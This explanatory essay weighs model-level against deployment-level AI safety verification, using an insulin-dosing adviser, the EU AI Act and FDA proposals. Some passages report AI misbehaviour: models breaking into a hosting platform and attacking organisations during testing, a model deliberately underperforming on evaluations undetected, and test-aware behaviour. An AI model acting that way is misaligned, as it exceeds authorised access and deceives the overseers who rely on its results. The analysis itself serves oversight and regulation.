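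Agents, models that act through software tools, can also cause harm that nobody intended. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents happened in the developers' own testing, so no check of a finished product could have prevented them. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

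The film recommender doesn't pose all of these hazards to the same degree. If it can only search a catalogue, it might explain an attack to a viewer, but it cannot carry one out. The same model could do much more damage once the product maker adds a web browser and a tool for running code. The developer can measure the model's abilities and inclinations, but the product maker controls what it can access.

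A survey of experts also supports checking the model itself. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts, in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure, about 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks. The three that stood out were outside audits of the model before release, risk assessments before release, and the sharing of information about safety incidents.

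### The EU's duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this reasoning into law. The Act calls a developer a "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model". Recital 101, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, gives providers "a particular role and responsibility" because many other companies' systems may be built on their models.

Under *Article 53*, every provider must document how it trained and tested its model and what the evaluations found, and must show this to regulators on request. It must also publish a summary of the training content, adopt a copyright policy, and give information about the model to the companies that build on it. Providers of openly licensed models with public weights are exempt from most of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risks as those that come from the most capable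 models, have a large effect on the EU market or on society, and can spread through the products built on a model.

*Article 55* adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
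- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties fit hazards that come with any use of the model better than they fit the insulin adviser's mistakes. *Recital 110* mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and interference with critical infrastructure, as well as major accidents and serious consequences for public health. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code names four risks that providers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health and safety. A dosing error that appeared in many products at once might count as one of these, but a mistake confined to one company's adviser probably would not.

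The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says it prefers to try technical talks with providers first and use these powers if the talks fall short.

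So far the Commission has used the mildest of these powers. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. If the companies won that point, the Act would be weaker where the argument for verifying the model at its developer is strongest, because no deployer was involved in these incidents.

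The Commission may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general models.

These duties apply earlier than the Act's rules for critical products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Other laws, including those on medical devices, apply in the meantime.

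### What developers test for critical uses

Developers test for some serious uses, most visibly in medicine. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that OpenAI worked for two years with 260 licensed physicians to develop the models behind its hospital products, and that the physicians also tried to provoke dangerous answers. OpenAI measures the results partly with HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* explains that physicians write the marking criteria, which cover accuracy, safety, clear communication and whether the model refers people to a doctor when it should.

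A benchmark of this kind can show that one model handles health questions better than another, but not how often the insulin adviser would give a harmful dose. On a related test for clinicians' questions, LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 0.660. An answer can lose marks for being incomplete or badly explained, so this score doesn't mean that a third of the model's answers would hurt someone.

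The tests can also go wrong. Nearly three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench figures because it had set up the earlier evaluations incorrectly. Anyone who had relied on the first figures inherited the mistake, much as products inherit a flaw in the model.

The Astra card mostly emphasises other topics. It opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important for the safety of the launch, which concern cyberattack, resistance to manipulation, behaviour in agent tasks, monitoring, and dangerous requests, including those from users under 18. None is about clinical accuracy or running infrastructure. For the main safety benchmarks, OpenAI tests the model without the extra safeguards its own products add, and uses cases chosen for their difficulty. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a shared model, but OpenAI warns in the card that the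 resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use.

The card also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. These tests were designed to provoke such behaviour, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than the previous model. Anthropic's finding about test awareness raises a similar doubt. As cheema points out, the company's latest card gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

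### Unforeseen uses and the cost to trivial ones

The main objection to relying on the developer is that it can't list every use of its model. A developer that anticipates questions about insulin may not anticipate questions about anticoagulants, or a farmer using the same chatbot to calculate a dose for a calf. Developers' published safety plans offer little reassurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. These companies seem unlikely to search harder for obscure medical uses than for catastrophic risks.

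Critics also object that setting the standard by the most critical use makes trivial uses more expensive. The increase depends on the developer's size. The test of the insulin adviser described earlier needed 3 million judgements and about 250,000 hours of clinicians' time, which would cost $50 million at an assumed $200 an hour. New versions of Anthropic's top models have recently arrived every ten to twelve weeks, so this estimate assumes that each version is used for 70 days. A developer whose model gives a billion answers a day could spread the cost over 70 billion answers, at about 0.07 cents each. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, or about 1.2 cents for a 300-token film suggestion. The test would add roughly 6% to the cost of that suggestion.

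A smaller developer with 10 million answers a day would pay about 7 cents an answer for the same test, nearly six times the price of the film suggestion. This is one reason the Ada Lovelace Institute worries that high compliance costs could favour large companies and suggests lighter requirements for small ones. Even the large developer would pay about 7 cents an answer if it had to test 100 critical uses as thoroughly as insulin dosing. It would also need about 625 clinicians working full time for ten weeks to finish just the insulin test before the next version arrived.

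Safeguards may burden trivial uses more than testing does. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The safeguards can also add risk by switching to a weaker model, since every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on that model.

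Developers can avoid some of this burden by offering different safeguards for the same weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The general public, including people asking about films, faces tighter limits because Anthropic knows less about who they are. This arrangement restricts access to the model's dangerous abilities but does not establish that the model doses insulin correctly.

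The Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't expect a check on the model to be enough for critical and high-risk areas. It proposes a second approval for products in those areas, with existing regulators such as medical agencies deciding which uses to allow.

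## The case for verifying each use

If each use is verified separately, most of the verification falls to the organisations that turn the model into a product and deploy it. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe until someone specifies what it will do, for whom and with how much authority. They doubt that tests of the model alone measure safety.

### What a model can't see

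Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing. A language model can write a persuasive email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open a link. Her real manager might send her the same email. It is an attack only if the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to that page. A developer could reliably prevent such emails only by making the model refuse to write any emails, which would also block a lot of legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences at the places where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

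Models now get more context than they did in 2024. An agent that writes an email may also build the page it links to, which gives the agent much more to judge by. But an attacker can still split the job across several sessions so that none contains the whole plan.

The essay is mainly about misuse, a narrower scope than its title suggests. Even there, Narayanan and Kapoor grant exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They think their argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and to prompt injection. They grant that studying models makes sense for understanding overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, but they leave that harm outside their scope, so the best-known essay for this position doesn't cover the insulin adviser.

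The phishing example also doesn't show that the deployer should do the checking. A company that sells an email-writing assistant may have no more information about the link than the model has, and the scanner that could catch the attack belongs to the victim's employer.

### The same errors in different products

Accidental harm needs a separate argument, and a short formula helps. Sort the questions that a product receives into kinds. For each kind s, let w(s) be its share of all the questions, e(s) the chance that the model answers wrongly, and h(s) the average harm that a wrong answer does. The expected harm per answer is then

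Σ w(s) · e(s) · h(s).

A developer testing the model alone can measure only the error rate, e, because the shares and the harms depend on the product. Suppose a model recommends a wrong dose for 10% of patients with failing kidneys but only 0.1% of other patients. In a general test where one patient in 10,000 has failing kidneys, the error rate is 0.101%. In a kidney clinic where half the patients have failing kidneys, it is about 5%, 50 times higher, although the model is the same.

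The developer could reply that publishing an error rate for each kind of question would let each clinic apply the formula using its own shares and harms. This would work if the developer could list the relevant kinds of question in advance, and if the error rates stayed the same inside the product.

Wang and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone could make such a list. A general model has no obvious target for tests, and it accepts almost any input. Wang and colleagues also think anyone who evaluates a foundation model alone will largely fall into a "framing trap," which means judging a system without the people and institutions around it. They make this criticism of S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm.

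They would still allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, but only if rules about uses were demonstrably impractical, the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Help with biological weapons might meet those conditions, but insulin dosing probably wouldn't, because a medical regulator can examine the finished dosing adviser.

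### Authorising a deployment

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorising AI for one deployment in one domain at a time, instead of giving a general verdict on the model. It mainly opposes requiring developers to explain a model's inner workings before anyone uses it in a sensitive field. It argues that society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. The paper calls for the same kinds of checks on AI.

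They argue that authorisation must be this narrow because a model's abilities are uneven even across similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, consultants worked faster and produced better work with AI on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, those who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

Konrad and colleagues set six requirements, which would apply to the insulin adviser roughly as follows.

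| Requirement | In the insulin adviser |
|---|---|
| A defined domain | Approval covers, say, adults with type 2 diabetes, and the product maker tracks how many real questions fall outside it |
| Outputs that others can check | Independent clinicians compare its doses with the right ones |
| Monitoring | The product maker looks for harmful doses and declining accuracy after release |
| Accountability | A named organisation answers for the doses |
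| A way to contest | Patients can ask for reasons and challenge a recommendation |
| Revocation | A threshold set in advance triggers restriction or withdrawal |

Each requirement scores 1 if the deployment meets and documents it and 0 if not, and the lowest score decides the result. Excellent test results therefore can't make up for a missing monitoring plan. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices authorised by the FDA, in which the documents for only 62 (9%) included a prospective study of performance after release. They say this gap alone would block authorisation under this scoring rule, so a regulator applying it strictly would have held back most of those devices.

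The scheme doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A yes-or-no score for checkable outputs can't distinguish 300 failure-free trials from 3 million, so a regulator would still need something like the integrity levels to set the amount. The comparison with surgeons is also consistent with some general verification, since a surgeon graduates from medical school before any hospital decides which operations she may perform.

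### Whether error rates survive inside a product

Even a perfect list of question types would be little use if error rates changed once a product maker added its own instructions. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-harm test that turns out differently for a plain chatbot and a cooking assistant, but reports no rates for that pair. It instead compares a plain chatbot with a medical and a financial assistant, all built on the same seven models with different system prompts. Another language model played hostile users with 32 personalities in conversations of up to seven turns, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

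| Product | Conversations with at least one harmful reply | Sexual content | Misinformation | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 11.0% | 23.6% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Medical assistant | 6.3% | 11.2% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Financial assistant | 3.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The harm rate varied threefold across products with the same weights. Some of that difference may come from the test, because each product had its own opening questions. The plain chatbot did worst, so a developer who tested only the chatbot would have overestimated these harms in the two specialist products. That error wastes money without endangering lives. However, a safety margin for sexual content provides no evidence about wrong doses, which the study didn't measure.

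Much smaller changes can also affect results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models on 160 harmful requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capital letters and the wording of the instructions. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one it varied by 20%. These models were much smaller than today's leading ones, whose scores may vary less. Still, a product maker's system prompt changes the input far more than capitalizing a few letters does.

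Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with crash testing. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has an equivalent theory for extending a language model's test results to untested wordings. The same argument applies to tests of finished products, since patients will write things no tester tried. Stanovsky and colleagues accept this and would not base approval on any benchmark. For high-risk applications, they want audits of real outputs and a human expert in control. For low-risk ones, including content recommendation, they would accept clear warnings to users.

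The form of the input can even change which model does better. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* compared two models on patients with low back pain. ChatGPT 5.1 reasoned better when given structured clinical information, but DeepSeek V3.2 gave more accurate preliminary diagnoses when given only the patient's main complaint. A company that chose a model by its results on structured clinical notes might therefore choose the wrong one for an app in which patients describe their own pain. Both models were also poor at detecting some serious conditions.

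### Who receives the advice

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering matters such as income, debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a given profile.

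The same answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. They scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, so the generic score was, if anything, too low for them.

Real users might volunteer some of this information, so Kempermann and colleagues also included as many as five facts from each profile in the question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. It made little difference whether the facts were those that users expected to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant, because the two sets were nearly the same.

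The exact size of the gap deserves little weight. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge against human experts, and a judge that has just read about debts and chronic illness may mark an answer down partly because the profile sounds alarming. The direction of the gap is more believable because it was the same for all three models in both fields. The gap may also give a product maker an advantage over the developer. The maker of an insulin adviser can require a patient's kidney results before the product recommends any dose, while the developer of a general chatbot has to work with whatever the patient types.

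### When people use the model

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then had GPT-4o play patients who consulted the same models.

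| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The trial shows that a model's excellent results when tested alone can be a poor predictor of its users' results. It doesn't show that chatbots led people to worse decisions about seeking care than an internet search would have.

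In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. The researchers infer that users left out necessary information, and in 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Much of the remaining loss occurred when users interpreted the replies. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking the right one. The advice was also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

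Other tests of the models would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues scored the same models on 236 medical exam questions matched to the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Results with simulated patients were only weakly related to results with real people for choosing a course of action, and unrelated for identifying conditions. Testing the models alone might not have identified the best one. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often alone and most often in conversation with people, although the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

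An insulin adviser could fail in the same way. Suppose a patient types that her glucose is high and that she has just eaten, but forgets to mention that she injected insulin an hour ago. The model may calculate a dose that is right for what she described but, added to the insulin already in her body, could cause dangerously low blood sugar. A test case written by a clinician would probably include the earlier injection, so the model would pass. The product maker could prevent the error by having the product ask about recent injections every time or read them from a connected insulin pen, but only a test of the finished product would show whether that worked.

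Evidence from one group of users is a weak guide to another, even among people with medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those who used a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical students presumably know which symptoms matter and can judge the model's suggestions. But expertise doesn't guarantee a gain. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

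### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so the gap may have narrowed. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't narrow it much, because the models on their own already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. A newer model would have to get more information out of its users and give clearer advice. Doctors learn to get this information by taking a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases.

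Current models may well be better at asking questions, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with them, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Studies without human participants suggest that more recent models still make some serious mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed and made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

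Tests of products can mislead too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product. In more than half of the emergencies, the product advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed far more often when family or friends played down the symptoms, and the changes were usually towards less urgent care.

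*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tried to reproduce part of this result with six general models, including GPT-5.2. In one version of the test, the researchers sent messages written as a patient might write them, with no system prompt and no fixed list of answers. The measured failures depended on the format of the test as well as on the model. The alarming figure for ChatGPT Health may therefore partly reflect how the evaluators asked. But the replication can't establish how often ChatGPT Health fails, because the researchers couldn't test it in their region, where it wasn't available.

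### Repeated work and hidden defects

Testing every use separately repeats work, as the earlier example of 100 product makers showed. But a shared test doesn't help with a patient who forgets to mention an injection, because whether she remembers it depends on what the adviser asks her.

Tests with users can also be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in under two months. The researchers' and doctors' time would have cost more, but a company developing a medical product could afford a trial of this kind. Such a trial can find large problems but is poor at ruling out rare ones. By the rule of three, even 600 flawless responses from one model would show only that its failure rate was probably below 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the limit set earlier for the insulin adviser.

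The stronger objection is that a product maker can't find some defects, such as a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect hidden objectives. They include such evidence in their scheme, but deny that it should decide whether a deployment goes ahead. In a clinical study they cite, researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than its answers reflected them. A developer who checked only the internals would have been too optimistic about what patients would read. The internals would still have helped anyone trying to fix the model, because they showed that it already held the information it needed, which a hospital checking only the answers would have missed.

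Some incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, happen before there is any product to authorise. A rule that requires verification for each use could cover such incidents only if it treated the developer's test as a use and the developer as the deployer. Wang and colleagues likewise say that developers should still be responsible for harm further down the chain, even though general models are difficult to judge, because developers keep control of the systems they release.

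## The case for dividing the work

A developer can't find out what patients will forget to tell an insulin adviser built on its model, and the adviser's maker can't find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Under the third answer, each checks the part it can. For this to work, the developer has to write down the conditions under which its evidence holds, and the product maker has to show that its product meets them. Carmakers and their suppliers already divide the work this way.

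### Parts made for an unknown car

A supplier often develops a part before it knows which car the part will go into. ISO 26262, the car-safety standard behind the ASIL grades, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about the car, designs and tests the part against them, and lists them as assumptions of use when it delivers the part. The carmaker then checks each assumption against the vehicle. If one is false, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover that vehicle, and the carmaker has to change the vehicle, change the part or test the difference.

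ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, for example when a radar's field of view is too narrow to detect a slow car around a bend. A language model that recommends a wrong dose is closer to the radar, because nothing in it has broken.

In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) apply ISO 21448 to a motion planner, the software that works out a car's path for the next six seconds. The planner has to serve three functions: one keeps the car in its lane under the driver's supervision, one changes lanes when the driver asks, and one drives on the motorway by itself. Like a foundation model, the planner is a single component used in products with different amounts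 of human oversight, although its range of uses is far narrower.

1. The supplier assumes a setting: German motorways without pedestrians or cyclists, temperatures from −20°C to 50°C, and speeds up to 130 km/h. It also assumes that the car has no trailer or roof rack, that the map is always accurate, and that other software reliably predicts how nearby vehicles will move.
2. It assumes safety requirements for the planner, since no carmaker has supplied any. The planner must produce a path within 30 milliseconds, for example, and the path must be free of collisions.
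3. It looks for conditions that could defeat the planner. A sudden loss of grip or a wild boar on the road might leave it without any safe path.
4. It improves the design, here by adding a backup planner, and narrows the permitted conditions. The minimum temperature rises to 4°C, the road must have a game fence, and the car must go slowly enough to stop within the planner's six seconds. If the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, for example, its top speed is 24 metres per second, or about 86 km/h.
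5. It gives the carmaker a list of integration requirements. The car must estimate the road's grip cautiously, and a separate emergency planner must deal with wrong-way drivers.
6. The carmaker establishes that the assumptions and requirements hold in the finished vehicle.

The planner becomes safer partly because the supplier promises less. But an assumption of use can pass a problem to someone else without solving it. No map is always accurate, so the carmaker has to cope with errors. Conrad and Schildbach carry out the supplier's analysis on paper, leave extensive simulation to future work, and don't attempt the carmaker's half.

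### A statement for the insulin adviser

A developer that wanted its model to support insulin dosing could write a similar statement. The assumptions below are invented for illustration.

| The developer's assumption | How the product maker could check it |
|---|---|
| The product uses the exact version that the developer tested, without fine-tuning | Record the version with every answer |
| Users are adults with type 2 diabetes who write in English | Screen users at sign-up and review a sample of conversations |
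| Each request includes weight, kidney results, current glucose and all recent insulin injections | Withhold the dose if anything is missing, and test with patients whether their entries are correct |
| The input contains no text from the open web | Limit retrieval to the clinic's own protocol |
| Separate software blocks doses above the doctor's maximum | Send it excessive doses and confirm that it blocks them |

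The statement would also have to give the evidence: how many cases the developer tested, where they came from, how many answers were harmful, and which groups, such as pregnant patients, the testing left out. Each assumption has to be specific enough to check. "Use with appropriate medical oversight" would be little help, because the product maker couldn't tell whether it had complied.

Dividing the evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing. A harmful dose reaches a patient only if the model recommends it and the product then fails to block it, so

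P(harm) = P(harmful dose) × P(not blocked, given a harmful dose).

To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000,000, the developer could show that the model recommends a harmful dose at most once in 10,000 answers, and the product maker could show that its checks miss at most 1 harmful dose in 100. To be 95% confident of both claims together, each party can test its own claim to 97.5% confidence. That takes about 37,000 failure-free cases for the developer and 370 for the product maker, instead of 3 million.

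Those 370 cases are hard to collect because they have to be harmful doses of the kind the model actually recommends, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, finding them would take 3.7 million answers. The product maker will therefore have to invent them, and the obvious ones to invent are very large doses. But a smaller dose can also be harmful, for example if the patient already injected insulin an hour earlier, and a cap on the dose would not block it.

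Good evidence can also mislead if it rests on a false assumption. Suppose the developer shows that the model gives a harmful dose only once in a million answers when the input lists all recent injections. If patients omit an injection from 1% of requests, and 1 in 100 of the resulting answers is harmful, the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit. The product maker would learn more from watching patients fill in the form than from running another million tests on complete cases.

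### The FDA's proposed Master File

In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA suggested a way for developers to supply their half of the evidence for medical products. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

The proposal extends an existing arrangement. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that it resembles the way the FDA treats the gel capsules that drug companies buy. The capsule manufacturer may want to keep its ingredients secret from its customers, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that uses the capsule, so the manufacturer can tell the FDA directly.

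Under the proposal, a developer could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses it supports, its known failures, its results on healthcare benchmarks and for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, the maker of the insulin adviser would refer to the file in its application. FDA reviewers could then read the file, but the developer would not have to show it to the maker. One file could serve many devices, which would save developers and reviewers from repeating work.

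The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves. The FDA would assess the finished device with its particular instructions, users and setting, which a file about the model can't describe.

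Keeping details secret works better for a capsule than for a language model. A drug company can use a capsule without knowing how it was made, as long as it knows how the capsule behaves. The adviser's maker, however, can't check whether its product fits the model developer's assumptions about use if it isn't allowed to read them. An FDA reviewer might notice a mismatch, but only after the maker had designed and tested the whole product. The developer could avoid this by publishing its assumptions and the model's known failures, and keeping only the architecture and training data confidential.

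Developers might not file anything. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA mentions a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and the file would give a regulator a list of the model's weaknesses. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA applications, thinks disclosure could become a selling point with medical customers. It also reports that in 2024 FDA staff suggested a master file for a foundation model.

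Few devices could use such a file yet. A US government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI, though that statement apparently leaves out UpDoc. The comment period on the paper closed on 19 October, and Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

EU law already divides the work. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer to give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. An annex to the Act lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not mention test results, which the developer has to document for regulators. A developer could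 therefore provide every item on the list without giving the adviser's maker a single error rate, although it might then struggle to show that it had explained the model's limitations.

The Act places heavier duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, which is a different role from the provider of a model. A company that builds the insulin adviser and sells it under its own name is the system's provider from the start. Under Article 25, another organisation can become the provider by putting its name on an existing high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by giving a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to recommend insulin doses could become a provider in this last way. The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help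 the provider needs. That agreement would be a natural place to record assumptions of use.

A company that modifies a foundation model can also become the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. A company above the threshold takes on a model provider's duties, but only for its own modification.

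Few product makers will reach that threshold. Suppose the adviser's maker fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of clinic conversations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the fine-tuning falls below the threshold by a factor of about 80,000. The threshold depends on the computing used to modify the model, regardless of how much its behaviour changes.

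Article 25 is among the high-risk rules that the 2026 amendments postponed. The full timetable is now as follows.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers must inform the companies that build on their models | August 2025, or August 2027 for models already on the market by August 2025 |
| The Commission can enforce the developers' duties | August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply | December 2027 |
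| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

Until the later dates, a product maker can ask a developer for the information Article 53 covers, but can't rely on Article 25 to get a written agreement about anything more.

### Vendors and operators

A second division of work is between the company that sells the finished product and the operator that uses it. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as the valves in a water plant.

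Under the principles, operators remain responsible for safe operation and should require vendors, by contract, to disclose where their products contain AI, how they use the operator's data, and what software and models the products depend on. Operators should also find out whether they can switch AI features off, and test a system away from live equipment before relying on it. For an assistant like EPRI's, the vendor would have to name the underlying model and explain whether alarm data leaves the site. The utility would then test the assistant on its own alarms, since only the utility knows which ones its staff can safely ignore.

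British healthcare is moving towards a similar arrangement. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes its "shared-responsibility model", which gives distinct duties to manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Sales contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should state which risk controls each party will maintain. One aim is to keep frontline staff from carrying all the responsibility once a product is in use. The Commission also wants a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to deploy a product.

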